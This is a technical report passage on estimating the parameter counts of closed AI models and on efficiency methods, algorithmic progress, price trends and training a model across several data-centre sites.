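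Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this idea into a test of 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. The hardest concern little-known places and computer scientists whom few people cite. Li gave the test to open-weight models and fitted a line:

score = *a* × log₁₀(total parameters) + *b*

A closed model's score then gives an estimate of its size. The first version, from April 2026, used 89 open-weight models and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters.

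#### The scoring error

Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found that the code did not match the paper. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, and according to the paper, a model's average on a level could fall below zero, but the code raised negative averages to zero. Small models guess more often, so the change raised their scores the most. This made the line flatter, so the same lead in score translated into a much larger model.

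They also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They did not consider this estimate reliable either, because it depended so heavily on the scoring.

Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. When he tried other scoring rules and sets of open models, his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Two of the scoring rules fitted the open models almost equally well (size explained 91% and 88% of the variation in scores) but gave estimates of 7.6 and 3.1 trillion. A good fit to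 open models therefore doesn't show which rule to trust for a closed one.

#### The revised estimates

The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters. It also removes 89 flawed questions and uses 93 open-weight models. Li now estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three.

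The sizes of the largest closed models are harder to estimate than those percentages suggest. A tenfold increase in size adds only 16 points to the score, so an error of five points doubles or halves the estimate. Li also had only two calibration models with a trillion parameters or more, at 1 and 1.6 trillion, so the figure for GPT-5.5 is an extrapolation. Adding Kimi K3 could now extend the calibration line.

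Without a penalty, a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that can't answer. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion parameters, compared with 892 billion for Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. On one of the harder levels, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower overall, which on Li's line corresponds to a model 22 times smaller. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

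The method does better on the few closed models with a stated or reported size. It estimates 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, compared with the 3 trillion that Musk's statement implies. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 620 billion, about a third of the reported 1.8 trillion but just inside the 90% interval.

Two of Li's other findings held up when the outside researchers checked them. Total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters do, so this method can detect a sparse model's inactive parameters, which its price mostly doesn't reflect. Newer open models are also no better at recalling obscure facts than older ones of the same size. But Li found that models of a given size improved by about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science reasoning, so a high reasoning score is poor evidence that a model is large.

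### Memorised public texts

Almost every developer trains on the Bible, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, because copies are all over the internet. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used 37 such texts to measure how much models had memorised. The test showed each model fragments of 4 to 24 words, 100 of each length from each text, and asked for the next word. Unlike Li's test, it did not need a separate AI model to grade the answers.

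Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, and used the results in two ways:

- **A fitted curve.** Nikolić combined each model's accuracy figures into a single number and fitted a curve from that number to size. Predictions for dense models left out of the fit were all within a factor of two, so half the predicted size serves as a lower bound.
- **Direct comparison.** If a closed model is significantly more accurate than a dense model of known size, Nikolić concludes that it has at least as many parameters.

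The final bound is the higher of the two results, which is 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4.

Nikolić tested these bounds on 16 sparse open-weight models, and every bound was below the model's true total parameter count. The bounds ranged from 86% of the total for WizardLM-2 8x22B to 11% for Xiaomi's trillion-parameter MiMo-V2-Pro. If the bounds for the closed models fell in the same range, Opus 4.6 would have between 500 billion and 3.9 trillion parameters, and GPT-5.4 between 130 billion and 1 trillion.

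The bounds are also less certain than the theory suggests. Nikolić argues that a sparse model cannot appear larger than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. But the curve put WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, at 302 billion, and the bound fell below the true size only because of the halving.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have the same bound of 111 billion parameters, which Nikolić takes as a sign that OpenAI stopped making its models larger. A simpler explanation is that the shared bound reflects which dense models they were compared with. All three bounds come from the direct comparison, where the next sizes up are 124 billion and then 405 billion, so OpenAI's models could differ several-fold in size and still get the same bound.

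Sonnet 4's score on Li's memorisation test corresponds to about 50 billion parameters, but Nikolić's lower bound for the same model, also from a memorisation study, is 405 billion. That supports Li's view that refusals, not a lack of knowledge, explain the low score.

### Comparing the estimates

The table gives sizes in trillions of parameters. The first estimate for GPT-4o follows from its score and Li's fitted line.

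| Model | Li's revised estimate | 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.12–1.2 | 0.11 | 0.2, from price and speed |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 | 0.33–3.4 | 0.11 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5–15 | not tested | 1.5, from the rerun of Li's first version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.24–2.5 | 0.41 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.50–5.1 | 0.43 | |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 0.62–6.3 | not tested | 3, implied by Musk |

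Some closed models almost certainly have more than a trillion parameters. The evidence is strongest for Grok 3 and Grok 4, because Musk's statement and Li's independent estimate roughly agree. GPT-5.5 probably also has more than a trillion, though the interval from the rerun extends well below that.

It is much less certain that any released closed model is larger than Kimi K3. The central estimate for GPT-5.5 is higher than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, but that figure lies well within both of the estimate's intervals. Closed models also don't need to be larger to perform as they do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

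Claude Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, but Anthropic has not published its size. The rumoured figure matches Nesov's calculation of the compute-optimal model size for 2026, but that calculation is of what a developer could train, so the match does not confirm the rumour. Li estimates that Claude Fable 5, a related Anthropic model, has 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, so 10 trillion is possible but near the top of the range.

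The evidence that closed models grew sharply from late 2025 is also mixed. The clearest sign is the fourfold jump in Li's estimates from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which Li considers a real increase in size. But if Musk's figures are right, xAI's Grok 3 already had 3 trillion parameters in February 2025, before large racks were common, and the later Grok 4.5 had half as many. By Nesov's formula, H100 servers could have run a model of Grok 3's size at roughly 30 to 40 tokens per second, so a developer willing to accept slow output did not have to wait for the new hardware.

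## Getting more from each chip: sparse models, lower precision and better algorithms

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computing a model needs for training or use, because developers have many ways to get more capability from the same chips. Some methods reduce the arithmetic needed for training, and others save memory or time when people use the model. Most require more of something else, such as memory or training data.

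### Sparse models

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 experts per layer for each token, plus one that every token uses. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them and leaves the other experts poorly trained. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use.

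Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple measured the benefit of sparsity in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). They trained models with fixed budgets between 3e19 and 1e21 FLOP and varied the share of inactive experts from zero to 98% (8x sparsity is roughly 88%, and 30x is roughly 97%). At every budget, sparser models predicted text better. As sparsity increased, the best total size rose and the best number of active parameters fell. A sparser model needs less compute per token, so it can be trained on more text with the same budget, and its extra parameters let it store more of what it learns. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate set of training runs.

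Abnar and colleagues do not convert the improvement into a compute saving. Nesov reads their charts as showing that a model with 8x sparsity matches a dense model trained with three times the compute, and that one with 30x sparsity matches a dense model trained with six times the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower figure of 2x, taken from earlier literature. The largest run in the Apple experiments used about a millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra, so any multiplier for frontier models is a long extrapolation.

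Sparser models also require more memory and more training text. The table uses Nesov's ratios of tokens to active parameters for a budget of 1e27 FLOP.

| Sparsity | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Training tokens | Equivalent dense compute (Nesov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 2.0 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 1.0 TB | 82 trillion | 1e27 |
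| 8x | 120 | 1.2 trillion | 9.4 trillion | 4.7 TB | 140 trillion | 3e27 |
| 30x | 240 | 0.8 trillion | 25 trillion | 12.5 TB | 200 trillion | 6e27 |

The 30x model would fill 93% of a GB200 rack's memory, before counting any stored conversations. Training it would also use all 200 trillion tokens of unique data that Nesov assumes developers can find. A developer with a larger budget would have to repeat text, which would lose some of the gain from sparsity.

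If memory sets the total number of parameters, extra sparsity can make a model worse by leaving too few of them active. Abnar and colleagues found that the best level of sparsity depended on total size, and that models below about 500 million parameters usually did best when dense. Sparse models also did worse at reading comprehension than dense models that predicted text equally well, probably because they do less computation per token. Writing out the reasoning step by step may make up for this, since the one sparse model tested this way gained more from longer answers than dense models with a similar number of active parameters would have.

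### Fewer bits per number

Besides saving memory, lower precision speeds up arithmetic on chips built for the smaller format. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists a GB200 rack at 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about twice its 8-bit speed. The newer GB300 does 1,080 quadrillion, about three times its 8-bit speed.

Computers store these numbers with a sign, an exponent that sets the size and a fraction that sets the digits. The usual FP8 format has four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction. Its largest value is 448 and its smallest positive value is about 0.002. Many of the corrections a model computes during training are much smaller, so they would round to zero and the model would learn nothing from them. FP4 has only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

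Engineers get round the narrow range with scaling factors. The software takes a block of numbers, finds the largest and stretches or shrinks the whole block to fit the format:

scale = largest number in the block ÷ largest value in the format

stored value = original number ÷ scale, rounded

Suppose the largest correction in a block is 0.0009. In FP8 the scale is 0.0009 ÷ 448, or about 0.000002. Dividing a correction of 0.0001 by the scale gives 49.8, which rounds to 48, the nearest FP8 value. Multiplying 48 by the scale gives 0.000096, an error of 4%. Without scaling, FP8 would have rounded the correction to zero.

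Scaling works badly when one number in a block is much larger than the others. In FP4, anything smaller than a 24th of the largest number rounds to zero, so a single outlier can turn the other numbers in its block to zero. Smaller blocks reduce how many numbers each outlier affects. DeepSeek-V3 uses one scale for every 128 activations (the intermediate results passed between layers), and Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses one for every 16 numbers. Each NVFP4 scale takes up 8 bits, so the format uses 4.5 bits per number in total.

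Two other errors build up over a long run. Adding thousands of small products to a large running total in low precision loses many of them, so DeepSeek regularly moved its partial sums into 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding to the nearest value can also shift many small corrections in the same direction, so Nvidia's method rounds them up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors cancel out on average.

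With these precautions, 8-bit training reduces quality very little. DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on two smaller models before it trained V3, and the prediction errors differed by less than 0.25%. For 4-bit training, the best evidence from 2025 is an Nvidia experiment with a 12-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the same as a version trained in 8 bits. However, Nvidia kept some sensitive layers in 16 bits, which reduces the speed gain, and the model was far smaller than frontier models. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the chips that make 4-bit training fast. It has since chosen 4-bit training for its much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra.

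Serving a model in 4 bits is easier than training one in 4 bits because a finished model's weights need no further corrections, and by 2026 it was routine for open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits and would need 2 terabytes at 16. For an earlier version, K2 Thinking, Moonshot simulated 4-bit rounding during the last stages of training so that the model learned to tolerate it. The company reported that text generation became about twice as fast.

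### Compressing the KV cache

Lower precision shrinks the KV cache as well as the parameters, but changing what the model stores in the cache saves much more memory. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. In ordinary attention, every layer has many "heads" that capture different relationships, and each head stores two lists of numbers per token, called a key and a value. With ordinary attention and 128 numbers per list, Kimi K2.6's 64 heads would store 16,384 numbers per token in every layer.

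Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short list that all the heads share, and the model learns to rebuild each head's keys and values from it. In Kimi K2.6 the shared list has 576 numbers, 28 times fewer than the full keys and values. Rebuilding the full lists for every new token would waste a lot of arithmetic, so the serving software merges that step into the model's other calculations and works directly on the compressed lists. Epoch AI estimates that this quadruples the arithmetic for attention, which is worthwhile when the chips are mostly waiting for data from memory.

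Compressing the caches makes each pass much faster in Epoch AI's theoretical model. A GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6 to 870 users, each with a conversation of about 8,500 tokens, reads 0.5 terabytes of parameters and about 0.24 terabytes of caches per pass, which takes 1.3 milliseconds at full bandwidth. With caches 28 times larger, the same pass would take about 13 milliseconds. Real systems are slower in both cases. The 111 test runs Epoch AI used to fit its model reached about 30% of peak bandwidth.

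With latent attention, the computation needed to read a prompt still grows with the square of its length, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Some models reduce this computation by replacing many of their full-attention layers with simpler kinds. Sliding-window layers use only recent tokens, sparse-attention layers select a few tokens from the whole text, and linear-attention layers keep a summary of fixed size. Kimi K3 has three linear layers for every full one, which cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter. The model may miss details that a layer has skipped or summarised.

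Epoch AI looked for signs of these designs in closed models by timing the first token of each answer. Adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt delayed GPT-5.6 Sol's first token by 0.14 seconds, and adding them to a million-token prompt delayed it by 0.32 seconds. For Claude Sonnet 5, the delay was 0.13 seconds at both lengths, so Anthropic probably relies much less on full attention. OpenAI has been moving in the same direction, as the part of the delay that grows with the square of prompt length was 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol.

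### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than writing one token because most of the time goes on reading parameters. It accepts the guesses up to the first one it disagrees with and adds the next token itself, so the quality of the text doesn't suffer. If each guess is right with probability *p* and the draft model makes *k* guesses:

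average tokens per pass = (1 − *p*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *p*)

A model that predicts four extra tokens, each with a 75% chance of being right, produces about three tokens per pass. DeepSeek-V3 predicts only one extra token, so it can produce at most two per pass, which is why DeepSeek measured a speedup of only 1.8x.

In Epoch AI's model, the best current systems generate text three times as fast for a given number of users. Nesov's assumption of three tokens per pass therefore looks more reasonable for 2026 than DeepSeek's older result suggested. The speedup across a whole request is only 1.6x to 2x, because guessing tokens ahead doesn't speed up reading the prompt. The gain also disappears in very large batches, where arithmetic becomes the limit and every wrong guess wastes computation.

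### Distilling large models into small ones

Distillation transfers some of a large model's ability to a smaller one that is cheaper to serve. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the single token that came next in the text, whereas in distillation a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible token. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might assign 90% to Canberra and 6% to Sydney, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. Developers can also train the student on text written by the teacher, even when the teacher is a competitor's model, a practice American companies have complained about.

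In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Training it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's large reasoning model R1, produced a model that solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Training it with reinforcement learning produced one that solved only 47%.

Training the teacher also takes compute. Other Apple researchers found in 2025 that distillation saves compute if the teacher already exists or will be used to train several students. Training a teacher for just one student generally uses more compute than training the small model directly.

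### Using ordinary memory

A server's main processors also have a large amount of ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than HBM and often unused during training. In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) use this memory to store statistics about word sequences. They counted every sequence of up to six tokens in a large public collection of text and stored the most likely continuations of each in a table of up to 797 gigabytes. As the model reads, software looks up the last few tokens in the table and adds to the model's input a hint about what usually follows them, so the model doesn't have to use its own parameters to learn that "the United States of" usually precedes "America".

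Ordinary models needed 46–89% more compute to predict text as well as models with the table. On practical tasks the advantage was smaller and less even, equivalent to 6–56% more compute. The largest model had a billion parameters. The gain may shrink in models with trillions of parameters, which have plenty of room to learn common phrases without the table.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

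Multiplying these gains together would overstate the total, because some overlap and several save nothing in training. Researchers instead estimate the overall rate of improvement by asking how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to 230 language models and found that the compute needed for a given prediction error fell by a factor of about 2.8 (usually rounded to 3) each year between 2012 and 2023. That adds up to a 22,000-fold improvement.

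Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that improvement by experiment but could explain only a small part of it. They removed modern techniques from small models one at a time and measured the extra compute needed to compensate. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, but all the techniques together gave 7.9x. Generous allowances for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to 76x.

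They explain most of the gap by scale. Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer replaced it, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer's prediction error falls faster as compute increases. If the reducible part of the error shrinks in proportion to C^−a for the old design and C^−b for the new one, where C is compute, then

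compute saving ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

Because *b* is larger than *a*, the saving grows as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to transformers saved 77x at 2017 compute levels and 352x at 2023 levels. The 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and text added 3.7x, and techniques that help equally at every scale added 2.6x. Combined, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. A developer working with 1e16 FLOP would have gained only about 20x over the same period.

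The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352x figure is also an extrapolation, and it is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. The finding that transformers' advantage grows with scale is more secure, because the advantage was already growing within the range tested.

Better training data may matter more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 1e19 FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed by 12x and newer designs by 3.7x. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the gains overlapped, so together they came to about 15x over six years (1.57x a year) rather than the 44x that multiplying them would give. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help large models less, since small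 ones have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also point out that many improvements in model design mainly made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, and an experiment this small can't measure that benefit.

Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that different assumptions could change some estimates of algorithmic progress by close to a factor of ten. Based on the evidence, 2x to 3x a year is a reasonable estimate for frontier pretraining. None of these estimates covers reinforcement learning.

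### How fast prices fall

The price of using AI has fallen much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. For a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, it fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75x a year. Two years later, they fall by 4.7x a year.

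Earlier studies by Epoch AI put the decline at 9x to 900x a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also earlier, found 5x to 10x a year and tried to separate the causes. After limiting the comparison to open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributed about 3x a year to better algorithms.

| Study | What it holds fixed | What it measures | Improvement per year |
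|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction error | Training compute | 2.8x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction error, at frontier scale | Training compute | 2.1x |
| Patel and Han | Test score, at small scale | Training compute | 1.6x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Test score | Price to the user | 5–10x |
| Roodman and Bye | Test score | Lowest price to the user | 13x |

Prices also depend on factors unrelated to training efficiency, such as cheaper chips and thinner margins. They can even fall when training becomes less efficient. A company that trains a small model on ten times the optimal amount of text, or trains a huge teacher model to produce a small student, uses more compute on training so that it can charge less for each answer.

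The lowest price for passing an old test is also a poor guide to what customers pay. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, followed 3,208 models and found that the listed price of a given model fell about 10% a year. After adjusting for better quality, the decline was 52% a year, or about 2.1x. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write many more tokens. However, the quality-adjusted estimate depends heavily on which tests are included. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models but changed the estimated decline by more than half.

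### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

AI companies could produce the same answers as last year with a fraction of the chips, but they are buying more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in its latest quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Lower prices have greatly increased AI use. Halving a price reduces total spending only if customers buy less than twice as much, and AI customers have been buying many times more. Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens processed has grown about 10x a year, both at Google and across all providers. The world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4x a year, so providers would have to cut the compute used per token by two thirds every year to keep up. These token counts are rough and combine small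 models with large ones. Much of the growth comes from agents that read long documents and work for hours. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, an average of about 700 million each.

Developers mostly use efficiency gains in training to build better models instead of cheaper ones. A company that halves the cost of a run can train the same model on half its chips, but its competitors will probably use all of theirs. It also has reason to keep buying chips if, as the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the most valuable improvements save more at larger scale. A company with more compute would then get more out of the same idea. It would also be more likely to discover such ideas, since some of them look unremarkable in small experiments.

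## Training one model across several sites

A developer that keeps buying chips will eventually need more power than one site can supply. It could spread the training run over several sites, but the chips have to combine their updates to the model's parameters after every step, and a step may take only a few seconds. The links between sites therefore need enough capacity to carry the updates and short enough delays that the chips don't sit idle for long.

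### How chips divide a run

Large runs combine several ways of dividing the work, which differ in how much the chips have to communicate.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch. Each group computes its own corrections to the parameters. The groups then exchange and average these corrections once per step, so all the copies stay identical.

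Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer among chips. Each chip computes only part of each result, so the chips have to exchange data several times per layer.

Pipeline parallelism, which divides the layers between chips, moves little data, but the later stages have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Developers shorten the wait by cutting each batch into pieces and sending them through one after another:

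idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

With eight stages and eight pieces, the chips sit idle 47% of the time. With 64 pieces, that falls to 10%.

### Exchanging updates for a trillion parameters

Suppose a developer splits the 100,000 H100s from the earlier example evenly between two sites and trains a dense model with a trillion parameters. Each batch has 60 million tokens, close to the largest that DeepSeek used for V3, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an October 2025 study. The arithmetic for one step takes

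6 × 1e12 × 6e7 ÷ (100,000 × 2e15 × 0.4) = 4.5 seconds

The sites then have to average their corrections. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each of N groups must receive at least 2(N − 1) ÷ N numbers per parameter. With two sites, each must therefore receive at least one number per parameter, which is 16 terabits per step for a one-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per number.

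| Link between the sites | Time to exchange corrections | Compared with the 4.5-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) | 4.4 hours | 3,600 times as long |
| 400 Gbps | 40 seconds | 9 times as long |
| 10 terabits per second (Tbps) | 1.6 seconds | 36% |
| 100 Tbps | 0.16 seconds | 4% |

Sparse models need even faster links, because the sites exchange corrections for all the parameters while the amount of arithmetic depends only on the active ones. At 8x sparsity, the arithmetic for each step would take 0.6 seconds, but the exchange would take as long as before.

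The capacity of the links between sites matters more than the distance. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a separation of 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds to each exchange. This delay is negligible for data parallelism, which needs only one exchange per step. Tensor parallelism would need about 400 exchanges per step for a model with 100 layers, adding two seconds of delay. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, it would also move roughly 400 times as much data. Data parallelism is therefore the natural choice between sites, with tensor parallelism kept inside each one.

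### Limits inside one cluster

Communication also limits how large a run can get at a single site. To finish a larger run in the same time, a developer needs more chips, and each chip then gets a smaller piece of every calculation. The arithmetic per chip shrinks faster than the data it has to exchange, so each chip spends more of its time waiting for data.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100 servers linked by InfiniBand. For dense models, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain in runs larger than about 2e28 FLOP, roughly 20 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. For sparse models, the threshold was 7e28 FLOP.

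At about 2e31 FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible however many chips the developer has. The calculation has to go through the layers in order, and each multiplication, with the exchange that follows, takes at least 9 microseconds or so. For a model with 100 layers, two multiplications per layer and a pass in each direction:

shortest step = 100 × 2 × 2 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.7e15 tokens, enough for 430 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training run would take 2.2e31 FLOP.

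Both limits rise with the square of the batch size, so batches ten times larger allow runs 100 times larger. But beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the corrections, because the corrections are already accurate. Faster links raise only the first limit. Linking all H100s at the speed of those inside one server would raise that limit from 2e28 to 4e29 FLOP. Also cutting all delays tenfold would raise it to 5e31 FLOP and raise the latency wall 100-fold.

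These limits are probably too low. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute. With the faster growth found in DeepSeek's research, their first limit rises to 3e33 FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. Epoch AI later relied on newer research in which the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. Extrapolating from that research gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a 5e28 FLOP run, 275 times the batch in the calculation above. That is a long extrapolation, but even a fraction of the increase would move both limits well beyond any run a developer could afford soon.

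### Fast fibre between sites

Epoch AI studied how a developer could train on 10 GW if no single site can supply it. The hypothetical run uses data centres beside 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 km of fibre. The data centres would hold about 3.7 million Blackwell chips in total, enough for a run of 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, or about 100 times the compute used for Grok 4.

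The model in Epoch's scenario has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch allows the exchange of corrections between sites to add at most 5% to each step, or about 250 milliseconds. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the corrections over 6,000 Tbps links takes about 190 milliseconds more. The run takes at most five days longer than it would at one site.

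Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion. Even if the network cost ten times as much, it would add less than 2% to the cost of the buildings and racks.

The assumed batch size is less certain than the assumed cost. With DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the same exchange could make the run 80% longer. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but the 24-millisecond delay would remain.

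Developers have published little about their own multi-site training runs. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings using data parallelism. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. OpenAI reportedly pretrained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once, though the distances between them are not public.

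In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. TechInformed reports that the company added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year and that the network serves OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own AI teams.

It is less clear how tightly the sites work together. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a system that allocates varied work, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, across the combined sites. That description could equally fit running separate jobs at each site or training a single model across both.

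### Exchanging updates less often

A developer without such fast links can let the sites train separately for a while between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. All the sites start with the same parameters, and each has its own share of the training data.
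2. Each site trains alone for a set number of ordinary steps, called inner steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An outer update uses the average to change the starting parameters, and every site begins the next round from the result.

For *M* sites:

average difference = (1 ÷ *M*) × sum of (starting parameters − each site's new parameters)

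Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and two sites end it with 0.90 and 0.94. The sites lowered it by 0.10 and 0.06, and subtracting the average, 0.08, would give 0.92, the same as averaging the two models. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so if the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it may go below 0.92. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

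With 500 inner steps, the sites in the two-site example would exchange 16 terabits every 38 minutes instead of every 4.5 seconds. If they did this in the background, a 7 Gbps link would be enough, compared with 3.6 Tbps for ordinary training.

Douillard and colleagues reported that DiLoCo on eight workers performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Later experiments found a penalty that grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) infers from the results of *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one node to eight is equivalent to training with 1.5 times less compute. The same trend would give a penalty of about 6x for 10,000 nodes, but only about 14% for two large sites.

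#### Later versions

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times while training continues, so the link between sites carries a steady flow of data instead of occasional bursts. When the exchanged values are sent as 4-bit numbers, the method needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI. A variant called DiLoCoX also splits the model between machines, and its developers reported using it to pretrain a 107-billion-parameter model (covered in Import AI, 2025).

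These versions still made every site wait for the slowest. Google DeepMind removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program collects parameter fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that breaks down can rejoin later with up-to-date parameters.

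The loss in quality was small. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by eight groups averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. On image tests, it scored 58.8%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary training. DeepMind found similar results for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and sparse models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters.

Most of these experiments simulated the failures and the distance between sites, but *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes a 12-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained across four US regions. Links of 2 to 5 Gbps connected the regions, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

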